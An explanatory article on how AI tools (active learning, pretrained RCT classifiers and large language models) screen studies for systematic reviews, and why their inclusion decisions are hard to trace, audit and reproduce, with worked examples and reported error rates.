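# Black-box AI tools in evidence synthesis: why study-inclusion decisions are hard to trace and audit

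## How a systematic review selects studies, and what an audit of the selection needs

Evidence synthesis is research that finds, selects and combines existing studies on a question instead of running a new one. Its main form is the systematic review, which *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) defines as a review that uses explicit, systematic methods to bring together the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question. Many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis, which pools the numerical results of several studies into one estimate. For example, five trials of the same blood-pressure drug may each be too small to settle whether it prevents strokes. A meta-analysis averages their results, normally giving more weight to the more precise trials, and the pooled estimate has a narrower margin of error than any single trial. The reliability of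 that estimate depends on which trials are included.

Most clinical guidelines are based on systematic reviews, as Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) explain in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*. A review can easily take more than a year, much of it spent sorting search results, sometimes tens of thousands, to find the handful of studies that qualify. Review teams have used software for part of this sorting for years. In a 2022 survey that Tahmasebi and colleagues cite, 89% of 253 reviewers, health technology assessors and guideline developers had used an automation tool, most often for sorting search results.

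Many of these tools are black boxes, meaning that users cannot inspect how the tool gets from input to decision. In their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025), four organisations that publish evidence syntheses (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) name this opacity as a risk. They contrast it with the rigor, transparency and reproducibility on which they say the field rests. How much transparency a black box removes depends on how much of the selection could be inspected when people did all of it, which varies greatly from step to step.

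### From protocol to flow diagram

Study selection begins with a protocol, a plan the review team writes before seeing any search results. It sets the question, the search and the eligibility criteria, and teams often lodge it in a public register. If a team wrote its criteria after reading the studies, it could, knowingly or not, pick rules that favour the results it liked. In *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, a 27-item checklist for reporting reviews, Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) therefore ask authors to name the register, say where readers can find the protocol and explain any later amendments.

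Eligibility criteria usually follow PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcome), to which teams add limits on study design, language or date. One review that Page, Moher and colleagues reproduce as a model included randomised trials in adults undergoing non-cardiac surgery but excluded organ transplants, because findings in patients who need immunosuppression may not apply to others. Two people applying a rule this specific should mostly reach the same verdict, but they may not if the question is vaguer. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) discusses an evaluation in which people screened studies for three reviews. They missed the fewest studies in the review with the narrowest question, which covered one population group, one intervention and one pathogen.

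Criteria also determine which reasons for exclusion are legitimate. Cochrane, an international network that produces health reviews, publishes mandatory conduct standards. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* allows a team to exclude a trial that never measured the outcome of interest, but not to exclude one merely because it reported that outcome in an unusable form. Trialists sometimes report selectively, and the review would then inherit their bias. Readers can tell the two kinds of exclusion apart only if the team records its reasons.

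The search is the most fully documented step. The team runs long strings of terms through several databases, and good practice is to report every string line by line, with the database and the date, so that someone else can repeat the search. Teams make their searches broad because screening cannot recover a study that the search missed, but broad searches also return a lot of irrelevant material. The guide *search strategy development* cites a count by Sampson and colleagues across 94 health reviews, in which a precision of roughly 3% was typical, meaning about three useful results in every hundred.

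Each search result is a record, usually a title and an abstract. One study may have several records, because a trial can produce a protocol, a main article and several follow-up papers. A review team starts with records and ends with studies, so it also has to note which records belong to which study.

Screening then runs in two passes. In the first, reviewers read titles and abstracts, reject records that are clearly ineligible and keep any that are doubtful. In the second, they obtain the full text of the remaining records and judge it against every criterion. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that each reviewer spends 0.9 minutes per record on the first pass and 7 minutes per record on the second.

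Review teams must document much more about studies they exclude after reading the full text than about those they exclude on title and abstract. Cochrane requires at least one explicit reason for each excluded study that a reader might reasonably have expected to find in the review. For exclusions on title and abstract, a count is enough. The published review includes a flow diagram showing how many records entered and left at each stage. In one example that Page, Moher and colleagues commend, the team found 1,333 records, screened 1,092 after removing duplicates, read 34 in full and included six papers. Under these rules, the team must give reasons for rejecting the 28 other papers it read in full, at least where a reader might have expected to see them included, but it can report the 1,058 records rejected earlier as a single number.

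The asymmetry is mostly due to labour. Adding a reason to a one-minute decision takes a lot of time when repeated for a thousand or ten thousand records, and many records fail several criteria at once. Recording reasons is still possible. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* describes algorithms that use the exclusion criteria reviewers select at the abstract stage to determine when one reviewer's rejection is enough. The algorithms kept 98 to 100% of eligible studies, and the approach suits records that fail several criteria or an objective one.

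Review software may also hold records that the published article leaves out. Wang and colleagues could analyse 329,332 individual decisions because the review centre they studied used a commercial program that tracked every one. Readers rarely see such a log. The PRISMA item on public materials names data collection forms, extracted data and analytic code, but a log of screening decisions would have to come under "any other materials".

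### Why two people screen, and how often they err

Having two people select studies independently, without seeing each other's decisions, protects a review against careless mistakes and individual bias. They settle disagreements by discussion or refer them to a third person. Standards differ on the stages at which they require this. Cochrane requires it for deciding whether a study meets the criteria and calls it "desirable, but not mandatory" for the first pass through titles and abstracts. JBI's *4.2.6 Selection of studies* prescribes two or more independent reviewers at both stages.

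The best measurement of what a second reviewer adds comes from a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. They recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, a platform where volunteers sort research records, and randomly assigned each person 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. After a training exercise, the participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract. The researchers treated the decisions in two published reviews as correct, making them the reference standard. A single reviewer kept 86.6% of the relevant studies, while a pair kept 97.5%.

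If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would miss the same study 1.8% of the time (13.4% of 13.4%). The observed 2.5% is a little higher, though within the trial's margin of error. Some overlap would be unsurprising, since an uninformative abstract can mislead both reviewers. Pairs also rejected fewer of the irrelevant records (68.7%, against 79.2% for single reviewers), as one would expect if a single vote is enough to keep a record.

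The 13% figure should not be generalized to all reviewers, because the participants were volunteers and experience seems to matter. Waffenschmidt and colleagues gathered 23 single screenings by nine reviewers and found that the median share of missed studies was 5%. It was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience. The range is more worrying than the medians, since one of the less experienced reviewers missed 11 of the 19 studies in one review.

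A second figure often cited in discussions of AI screening, a total error rate of 10.76%, is easy to misread. It comes from Wang and colleagues' study of 25 reviews by one American evidence centre, covering 139,467 records. They counted as an error any single reviewer's decision on an abstract that disagreed with the final list of included studies, whether it was a false exclusion or a false inclusion. Only 5.48% of the records ended up in a review. Each of those must have had at least one vote in favour at the abstract stage, so at most one of its two decisions can have been wrong. False exclusions therefore account for at most 2.74 of the 10.76 percentage points. The remaining errors, roughly three quarters or more of the total, came from keeping records that later proved ineligible, as reviewers are supposed to do when an abstract leaves them in doubt.

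A total error rate is a poor measure of a screening tool. Judged against the same final list, a reviewer who rejected every record unread would have had an error rate of about 5.5%, half that of the real reviewers, but would have missed every study on the list.

### Ten thousand records

In a hypothetical example, a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible. A tool screens them first, keeping 1,000 for the reviewers and rejecting 9,000. The 1,000 kept records include 95 of the eligible ones, and the other five are among the rejected.

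| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the tool | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |
| Rejected by the tool | 5 | 8,995 | 9,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of eligible records that the tool keeps, here 95 / 100 = 95%. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that it rejects, here 8,995 / 9,900 = 90.9%. Precision is the share of kept records that are eligible, here 95 / 1,000 = 9.5%. This precision is low, but it is up from 1% before screening, and the reviewers have nine tenths fewer records to read.

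The team will learn the tool's precision because people go on to examine all 1,000 records it kept. The team will not learn the other two figures, which depend on the lower row of the table, because nobody has read the 9,000 records the tool rejected. The team therefore doesn't know that 5 of them were relevant and 8,995 were not.

Filling in that row can require a second group to screen every record. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a continually updated review, Cochrane Crowd volunteers screened 10,198 records, kept 695 and rejected 9,503. They kept 109 of the 123 eligible studies, a sensitivity of 89%, and rejected the other 14. The review team could count those 14 because its own members had also screened all 10,198 records. The team attributed the misses partly to a training module with only five practice records, and partly to trials with non-clinical participants,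 which were harder to recognise.

Reviewers spend time looking more closely at the 905 wrongly kept records in the table, find the wrong population or the wrong design, and reject them, giving a reason if the records got as far as the full text. The five wrongly rejected records are not checked again. Nobody orders the full text, so nobody finds out that the abstract was misleading, and the records are counted among the 9,000 in the flow diagram. How much their absence shifts a pooled result depends on which five they are. Purely human screening has the same problem. Wang and colleagues note that when both reviewers wrongly reject an abstract it "disappears from the process", so their error rate could not include such cases.

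Reviewers can sometimes recover studies they wrongly excluded during screening. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, describe an orthopaedic review with 134 eligible publications. Two screeners had excluded 11 of these, which the database search had found, because the titles and abstracts contained too little information. The team recovered all 11 from the reference lists of the studies it had included. Contacting key authors and following later citations recovered none. This is one review, and Affengruber and colleagues rated the evaluation as having a high risk of bias. Checking reference lists also finds only studies that the included papers cite, so it would miss a recent trial that nobody has cited yet, and 11 is therefore a minimum for the number wrongly excluded.

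### Traceable, auditable, reproducible

People who complain that AI screening is opaque may mean that its decisions are hard to trace, audit or reproduce, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A decision is traceable if someone can later find out the input, the tool and settings used, the output, and whether a person changed it. A set of decisions is auditable if an outsider can check, with reasonable effort, whether they were correct. A decision is reproducible if the team gets the same result when it runs the step again.

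If the team in the example keeps a complete log of each of the 10,000 records, with its text, the tool's version and settings, the score and any human correction, every decision is traceable. But if the main criterion was "relevant to primary care" and the vendor has since replaced the model, an outsider who checks a rejected record cannot tell whether the rejection was a mistake. The criterion does not settle the question, and running the tool again may give a different answer.

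Another team keeps no log but publishes precise criteria and all 10,000 records, each marked kept or rejected. An outsider can take rejected records and judge them against the criteria. Rereading all 9,000 rejected records would take about 135 hours at 0.9 minutes each, so the audit will cover only some of them, but it is feasible. The outsider cannot discover whether a given mistake came from the tool or from a tired colleague who overruled it, and a second run might not repeat the mistake.

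A third team uses a frozen model that always returns the same answer for the same record. Its decisions are perfectly reproducible, but it wrongly excludes the same five eligible studies on every run. If the team saved only the totals, nobody can look up the decision on a particular record, and an outsider without access to the software cannot check the selection.

Human screening under the usual rules is not fully transparent either. A reviewer who rejects an abstract normally records a vote but no reason, and reviewers in the trial and the older evaluations differed enough that another person might well have voted the other way. If the software recorded who voted, the team can at least ask that reviewer, but someone who spent a minute on the abstract months ago may be able to do little more than read it again.

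## How screening tools reach a decision, and where the reason is lost

Most screening tools in 2026 work in one of three ways. Active-learning tools rank unread records by how closely they resemble those reviewers have already kept. Classifiers trained beforehand score each record and reject everything below a cut-off. Large language models (LLMs), the general text models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are given the written eligibility criteria and generate an answer for each record. Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, mapped 222 studies of AI tools published between 2021 and early 2025. About three in ten dealt only with traditional machine learning (which includes active learning and most trained classifiers), and about as many dealt with OpenAI's GPT models. None of the 222 compared a traditional tool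 with an LLM.

An invented abstract makes the differences easier to follow. A review asks whether exercise prevents falls in older people, and its protocol admits only randomised trials with participants aged 65 or over. The search returns the abstract of a trial that randomly assigned 240 adults, mean age 63, to twelve weeks of balance exercise or to their usual activities, and counted falls over the next year. A strict reviewer rejects the record because some participants must have been under 65, while a cautious one keeps it because the full text may report separate results for those aged 65 or over. Unless the protocol covers trials with mixed ages, either decision is defensible, and either reviewer could explain it in one sentence about age.

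### Active learning

ASReview, an open-source program from Utrecht University, is among the best documented of the active-learning tools. *ASReview LAB v.2* (De Bruin, Lombaers and colleagues, 2025) describes its cycle. The reviewer imports the records and can mark a few as relevant or irrelevant. Otherwise, the program presents records at random until the reviewer has marked at least one of each. A feature extractor turns the text of each record into numbers. A classifier, trained on the decisions made so far, scores the unread records, with a correction for the scarcity of relevant ones. The program then presents the next record, normally the one with the highest score, and the reviewer keeps or rejects it. The program retrains the classifier on the enlarged set of decisions and reorders the queue.

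The numbers come from word counts. ASReview uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which in its basic form multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a record by log(N/n), where N is the number of records and n the number that contain the word. Rare words count for more because they separate records better than common ones. In a set of 5,000 records, "exercise" might occur in 2,500 and "balance" in 250. Each use of "exercise" then counts for the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7, and each use of "balance" for the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0.

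The classifier multiplies each of these numbers, x, by a weight, w, adds up the products and adds a constant, b. Logistic regression, one of the classifiers on offer, converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Suppose the team's decisions so far have produced weights of 1.4 for "exercise", 1.1 for "falls", 0.6 for "balance" and 1.5 for "older", with b = −2.5. For simplicity, x is 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The invented abstract contains all of these words except "older", so its total is 1.4 + 1.1 + 0.6 − 2.5 = 0.6, which gives p = 0.65. If the abstract had included the phrase "older adults", the total would be 2.1 and p would be 0.89, even though the participants and their mean age would be the same.

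The reviewers then reject a run of exercise trials in young office workers, and retraining lowers the weight for "exercise" to 0.5. The total for the invented abstract drops to −0.3 and p to 0.43. The record moves down the queue, although nobody has looked at it and its text is unchanged.

ASReview's current default is a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates kept from rejected records by the widest margin. It outputs the total instead of a probability. For a given set of weights, both rank records in the same order, since p rises whenever the total does. According to ASReview's *AI Models*, the default also counts pairs of neighbouring words, so "older adults" gets its own weight.

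The calculation does not represent the rule that participants must be 65 or over. The string "63" is at most an entry in the word list, probably too rare to have gained much weight, and the program cannot compare it with 65. The criteria affect the ranking only through the decisions of the people who apply them. Rayyan, a commercial screening platform, tells its users that its Relevance Ranking does not take their criteria as input and learns only from their votes.

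A tool that ranks records by their words should find the right topic more easily than the right kind of study. In *Evaluating the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Systematic Review Abstract Screening*, Akaraci, Jones and colleagues tested six free tools, including ASReview, Rayyan and Abstrackr, on 2,212 abstracts from a finished review of reviews. To be included, a record had to be a systematic review on the right subject. No tool placed more than half of the included studies in the first quarter of its queue, where a random order would have placed about a quarter of them. They noted that the tools handled study design poorly. However, this was one dataset with an unusual requirement, and de Bruin and colleagues cite many simulations in which active learning clearly beats reading in random order.

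Products differ in how much of this they show the reviewer. Rayyan publishes its method, an SVM that uses single words, word pairs and subject headings and starts once the team has made 50 decisions, including at least five inclusions and five exclusions. On screen, however, each undecided record shows one of five levels, from "most likely to include" to "most likely to exclude", while the software sorts by a finer internal score. Even in Blind Mode, which hides reviewers' votes from one another, Rayyan computes these levels from the whole team's votes. Two reviewers working separately may therefore each see ratings that the other's votes helped to produce, which weakens the independence that using two screeners is meant to provide.

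The ranking matters most for records that reviewers never reach. In a worked example in its documentation, ASReview replays a finished review of 4,544 records and finds the last relevant one after 322 decisions. The replay can stop there because the relevant records are already known, but a real team needs a stopping rule. Under the protocol *Health system interventions to floods and heatwaves for maternal and child health*, for example, reviewers stop after an unbroken run of irrelevant records equal to 10% of the set, which came to between 355 and 822 records.

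When a team stops screening, every record further down the queue counts as excluded, although no person has judged it and the tool has only ranked it. If the exercise trial is ranked 2,000th and the team stops at 1,900, the trial is excluded only because of its rank, which depended on decisions about other records. Teams can avoid this by screening every record, as Covidence, another commercial platform, specifies. Ranking then changes only the order of the work.

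### Classifiers trained beforehand

An active-learning model starts afresh with each review, whereas a classifier trained beforehand has its weights and cut-off set before the review begins. The best-documented classifier of this kind only identifies whether a record reports a randomised controlled trial (RCT). Thomas, McDonald and colleagues built it for Cochrane and described it in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (2021).

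Thomas and colleagues trained the classifier on 280,620 records that volunteers on Cochrane Crowd had labelled, 20,454 of them trials. It combines two SVMs. One uses single words and runs of two or three words, so that "randomized controlled trial" counts as a unit. The other uses single words and was trained on extra copies of the trials, because trials made up only 7% of the records. The combined output ranged from about −1 to +8 and was hard to interpret, so they fitted a logistic curve that converts it into a score between 0 and 1.

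Thomas and colleagues set the cut-off on different data, 49,025 records that another team had collected in 2000 and 2001 and checked against the full texts. Of these records, 1,587 were trials. Cochrane's information specialists had asked for a sensitivity of at least 99% and put this ahead of any saving in labour, so Thomas and colleagues ranked the records by score, worked down until they had passed 99% of the trials, and used the score at that point as the cut-off. About 16 trials lay below it, along with some 28,000 other records. The old records made this a demanding test, because trial reports from that period were less consistently worded and some abstracts gave no sign that the study was a trial.

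Thomas and colleagues used a third dataset to test whether the cut-off would hold elsewhere. Among 44,007 trials already included in Cochrane reviews, all with reasonably full abstracts, the classifier missed 224 (0.5%), mostly older reports. When they added records with little or no abstract, the share missed rose to about 6%, so Cochrane sends records with very short titles or abstracts to people instead.

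The reason for the cut-off is therefore documented, including who asked for it, but the reason a particular record fell below it is a sum of thousands of weights. The invented exercise trial passes easily because "randomly assigned" is strong evidence of a trial. The classifier does not assess age, so the team still has to decide about the 63-year-olds.

With different wording, the same trial could be excluded at this step. Moberg and Gornitzki (2025) ran the classifier on 1,103 trials from Swedish government assessments in *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier*. It missed four, none of which used trial terms in the title or abstract. Three of the four were labeled as RCTs in the MEDLINE database, but the classifier ignores such labels because new records usually lack them. An auditor who knows this can predict what sort of trial the classifier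 will miss, but no one can do the same for a record at the bottom of an active-learning queue.

Reviewers often do not see the score. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, describes its use of the tool in a public transparency record, *Cochrane Randomised Controlled Trials (RCT) Classifier*. When a reviewer ticks the option to exclude non-RCTs, the software rejects every record that scores below 0.244 and never shows the score. Yet Cochrane's specialists had made a visible probability score one of their conditions for adopting the classifier. Covidence reduces the score to a tag, "Possible RCT" or "Not RCT". Cochrane offers the scores for records in its trials register on request, according to its *Data and tools* page.

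A score of 0.244 probably does not mean a one-in-four chance that the record is a trial, though a reviewer who did see it might read it that way. In the published figures, only about 8% of the calibration records above the cut-off were trials, which could hardly happen if each had at least a 24% chance. Either the score overstates the odds near the cut-off, or the version at NICE uses another scale. The score is useful for ranking records, and 0.244 marks a point in that ranking.

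The same score can also be used without permanently rejecting records. In one workflow for continually updated reviews, Cochrane sends records that score 10 to 100 on a hundred-point scale to the review's authors and those that score 0 to 9 to the volunteers. People read every record, and the score only determines which group reads it. Covidence, by contrast, removes apparent non-trials from screening, but it keeps them in a list from which a reviewer can move any record back. An outsider with access to that list can audit the classifier's rejections one by one.

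Some commercial platforms combine the two approaches by training a classifier on the review's own decisions and then counting its decisions as votes. Nested Knowledge's *Screening Model & Robot Screener* describes an ensemble of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the record's text, metadata and citations. Together the trees produce a probability of inclusion. The company warns that its automated screener may introduce errors that nobody reviews. DistillerSR can also use its classifier, an SVM, to check reviewers' decisions. Its *Does the DistillerAI change my data* describes a function that lists records people seem to have excluded by mistake, without changing their decisions.

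### Large language models

An LLM generates text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks the most likely one or chooses partly at random. A screening tool puts the record and the criteria in a prompt, sends it to the model and interprets the reply as a decision.

*AISysRev* (Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that makes most of these steps visible. The user uploads titles and abstracts, enters the criteria, chooses one or more models, and can add examples of papers that people have already judged. For each record, every model returns a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 7 and a number between 0 and 1, both overall and for each criterion. Reviewers can read these answers beside the abstract or sort the records by the 0-to-1 number, averaged across models.

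Here the age rule does enter the calculation. An LLM given the exercise abstract and asked for one overall verdict might return "exclude", because 63 is below 65, or "include", because some participants may well have been over 65. An instruction to keep doubtful records would favour "include". So the decision depends partly on a prompt instruction that the protocol may not mention.

Asking about each criterion separately shows which one is in doubt. For example, the answers might be yes for randomised, exercise and falls measured, but unclear for aged 65 or over. An ordinary line of code then turns these answers into a decision. If the code requires four clear yeses, the trial is excluded, but if it rejects only on a clear no, the trial goes through to full text. A reader cannot tell from the criteria which rule the code uses.

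Voting among models adds another such rule. Suppose three models return 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for the exercise trial. A majority vote rejects it, and so does the average of 0.4. The trial is kept if one vote in favour is enough, as is common when two people screen. Replacing such a pair with a majority vote of three models therefore makes exclusion easier, even if each model is as accurate as a human reviewer.

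An LLM's scores resemble a classifier's but have a different origin. Thomas and colleagues fitted their scores to 49,025 records whose true status was known. An LLM that returns 0.3 has generated the characters "0.3", and there is no guarantee that three in ten such records are eligible. A team can check this by running its prompt on records it has already judged. In April 2026, EPPI-Reviewer, the review software of the EPPI Centre at University College London, gained a page for comparing prompts and models in this way, according to EPPI Centre's *Latest Changes* (2026).

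Software also has to parse the generated text, which means converting it into a decision. A parser that only searches for the word "include" would keep a record even if the model had answered "I would not include this trial". AISysRev avoids this by requiring answers in a fixed format. A software library corrects answers that break the format, and the tool resends requests that fail. Every such tool needs a policy for answers it still cannot interpret. If the policy is to treat a missing answer as "exclude", a technical fault looks the same in the results as a rejection by the model.

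Huotala and colleagues tried the tool on 137 papers for an update of their own review of time pressure in software engineering. They judged 113 easy and 24 borderline. One borderline abstract, on programming contests, mentioned time pressure only among its findings, and the models often wrongly rejected it. Another mentioned time pressure as background to a technical method, and the models frequently kept it. The three models were small ones from 2025, and stronger models may do better. But the exercise trial is borderline in the same way, because its abstract does not contain the fact needed to decide.

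The makers' documentation shows that LLM screening had spread unevenly by late 2026. Rayyan's AI Reviewer suggests include or exclude only after the team has entered criteria, and its AI Analyzer adds notes justifying its recommendation. EPPI-Reviewer supports GPT, Claude and other models. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool that offers active learning, which runs on the reviewer's own computer, and an LLM mode, which sends titles and abstracts to an outside provider. Covidence's list of AI features, updated in November 2026, includes an LLM for data extraction but none for screening. De Bruin and colleagues oppose handing screening over to LLMs and would use them at most to check human decisions.

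### Secrecy, complexity and steps nobody stored

If the exercise trial disappeared from a review, the team might be unable to explain why for any of three reasons. The vendor may keep the method secret. The method may be public but too complex for a person to follow. Or the method may be public and simple, but nobody saved the details of this decision. A tool can have one of these problems without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

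| Tool | Secrecy | Complexity | Not stored or not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASReview, default model | None, open source | Low, one weight per word or word pair | Rankings before the last one |
| ASReview, "heavy" and multilingual models | None, open source | High | Rankings before the last one |
| RCT classifier at NICE | Little, source code public | Low | Score hidden from reviewers |
| Rayyan, Relevance Ranking | Method published, exact score internal | Low | Ratings never recorded as decisions |
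| Rayyan, AI Reviewer | High | High | Depends on the vendor |
| Nested Knowledge, screening model | Partial, method described | Medium, many decision trees | Earlier models cannot be restored |
| AISysRev | Open code, but most models belong to companies | High | Answers the software corrected |

Critics of commercial tools usually complain about secrecy. Huotala and colleagues write that Elicit, Consensus and Rayyan limit what users can see of the models, settings and prompts. In *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses*, written for ecologists at a Norwegian research institute, Grainger and Singsaas warn that Rayyan's machine-learning suggestions are not transparent. That is only half true of Rayyan's older rating feature, for which the company names the algorithm, the inputs and the minimum number of decisions. The criticism fits the LLM features better,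 because the prompt and the choice of model shape the answer.

Covidence names the developer of its sorting model and cites a 2014 paper that explains the method. But the text it offers authors for their methods sections reads "version not supplied", so a reader would know the kind of model but not which one ranked the records. Open tools can leave a similar gap. *TiAb Review Plugin* uses what it calls ASReview's default algorithm, TF-IDF with naive Bayes. That was the default in version 1, but version 2 replaced it with an SVM, so "ASReview's default algorithm" alone could mean either.

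Some models remain hard to interpret even after the vendor has published everything. With a word-based SVM, someone could print the weights and list the five words that did most to move the exercise trial up or down. Few reviewers will do so, but the explanation exists and is correct. ASReview's "heavy" model first converts each abstract into an embedding, a list of about a thousand numbers that together represent its meaning. The SVM then weights each number, but none of them corresponds to a word. *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews* describes a more complex approach for trial classifiers, which feeds the outputs of several language models into an ensemble of decision trees.

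The gain from this extra complexity can be small. De Bruin and colleagues compared rankings on 24 finished reviews, measuring how far each ranking fell short of the ideal order. The word-based default scored 0.0623 and the heavy model 0.0610, where lower is better. That gap is smaller than the usual variation between runs with different starting records. The multilingual model did slightly worse, at 0.0640. Thomas and colleagues chose SVMs because their earlier work had found them about as accurate as neural networks for this task, and faster. For ranking records by topic, then, a team loses little performance by choosing a model that someone could read. An LLM, unlike a word count, can compare numbers such as 63 and 65, so its loss of readability at least comes with a new function.

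Unrecorded steps are the most mundane of the three problems and the easiest to overlook, because they can affect even an open, simple tool. Moberg and Gornitzki found that one export format from the Ovid database put stray characters into some abstracts, and the classifier's sensitivity dropped slightly. The classifier had received different text from what the reviewers saw in the database. At NICE, the supplier discards the titles and abstracts as soon as it has returned the scores, so only NICE's own copy can show what went in. ASReview stores the time, model type and number of training records for every decision, but it keeps only the last ranking. Nested Knowledge lists its earlier trained models, but users cannot go back to one.

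LLM tools have more places where the reason for a decision can be lost. A vendor may wrap the team's criteria in a longer prompt that users never see, though EPPI-Reviewer's April 2026 update lets users write the general prompt themselves. A program may cut a long text to fit a length limit. It may also correct or discard a badly formatted answer and save only the final one. Running the step again may not recover what was lost, since the same prompt can produce a different answer.

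Suppose the exercise abstract had ended with separate results for participants over 65, and the software had cut off that sentence before sending the text to an LLM. If the LLM then returned "exclude, mean age below 65", it would have applied the criterion correctly to the text it received. The stored reason would look sound, but anyone who read the full abstract would think the LLM had overlooked the last sentence. Only a copy of the text sent to the LLM would show that the software had caused the error.

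## Why the same record can get a different answer later

A team that sends the abstract of the exercise trial (mean age 63) to the same LLM twice may get "include" the first time and "exclude" the second. The software can pick each word partly at random, and small rounding errors remain even after the team turns this randomness off. The answer can also change when the vendor replaces the model or the team edits its prompt. Cochrane's RCT classifier gives the same result each time unless someone changes its weights, its cut-off or the text. With an active-learning tool, the answer can depend on the order in which reviewers label the records.

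### Chance and rounding

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks an LLM's next token (a word or part of a word). In effect, the software raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that after reading the exercise abstract, the model gives "include" a probability of 0.55 and "exclude" 0.45. At T = 1, the answer will be "exclude" in 45% of runs. At T = 0.5, the software squares both probabilities before rescaling, and "exclude" falls to 40% of runs. At T = 0, the software always picks the more likely word, so the answer is "include" every time.

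If a model assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to the two possible answers for a record, the unlikely answer appears about once in a hundred runs at T = 1 and about once in ten thousand at T = 0.5. Chance therefore mostly affects borderline records. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can vary more between runs, because one different word early on can change all the text that follows, including the verdict.

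Most hosted services can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, the setting that ought to prevent this. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The model answered the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

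The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. An LLM does a huge number of these additions for every token.

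The same record can get a different answer later because the server's load varies. A hosted service processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added. This can very slightly shift the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, which can change the answer only if two words are almost tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives another common explanation, that graphics chips work on many sums in parallel and may combine them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is incomplete, since a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

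Some services and most local programs let users fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this makes the random choice of words repeatable but does not prevent differences caused by batching. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested full-text selection for five reviews. Two open-weight models with fixed seeds made identical decisions in three runs. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did not allow a fixed seed, the number of studies left for reviewers to check in one of the reviews ranged from 78 to 82 across runs.

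Models can differ widely in how consistently they rate the same paper. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) had 12 LLMs rate 518 papers from two reviews, five times each at temperature 0. Agreement between the repeated ratings ranged from 0.55 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 1.0 (Llama 3.3 70B), where 1 means identical ratings. They ran the tests between May and October 2025, and newer models have since overtaken those tested.

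### New models and new prompts

Vendors of hosted models can change a model, or the software around it, without telling users, and they eventually retire old versions. The model name a team reports may not identify the version it used. In Hida and colleagues' list, "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022" includes the date of a particular snapshot, but "gpt-4o" does not, so a reader who sees "GPT-4o" in a methods section cannot tell which snapshot the team used. Chat websites usually show even less detail about the version.

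When a company updates a model without announcing it, outsiders can rarely prove it, because the effect looks like chance. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 165 records from an orthopaedic review on 12 October 2025 and again on 1 November. GPT-5 rejected 103 records the first time and 126 the second. Only 94 were rejected both times, so its decision changed on 41 records, a quarter of the set. GPT-5 Pro changed its decision on 9 records and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 11. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this was chance and how much was due to something that changed during those three weeks.

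When a vendor retires a model, the team has to choose another, and models with similar overall scores can miss very different numbers of eligible papers. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) compared seven older models with eight newer ones on 1,726 papers from 24 reviews. GPT-4o missed 128 of the eligible papers (36%), and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 221 (62%). Yet GPT-4o scored 0.44 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.46 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four kinds of right and wrong decision into one number with a maximum of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 was much stricter, so it wrongly kept fewer papers, and in the score this made up for the 93 additional eligible papers it missed. On average, the newer models missed 59% of eligible papers and the older ones missed 49%.

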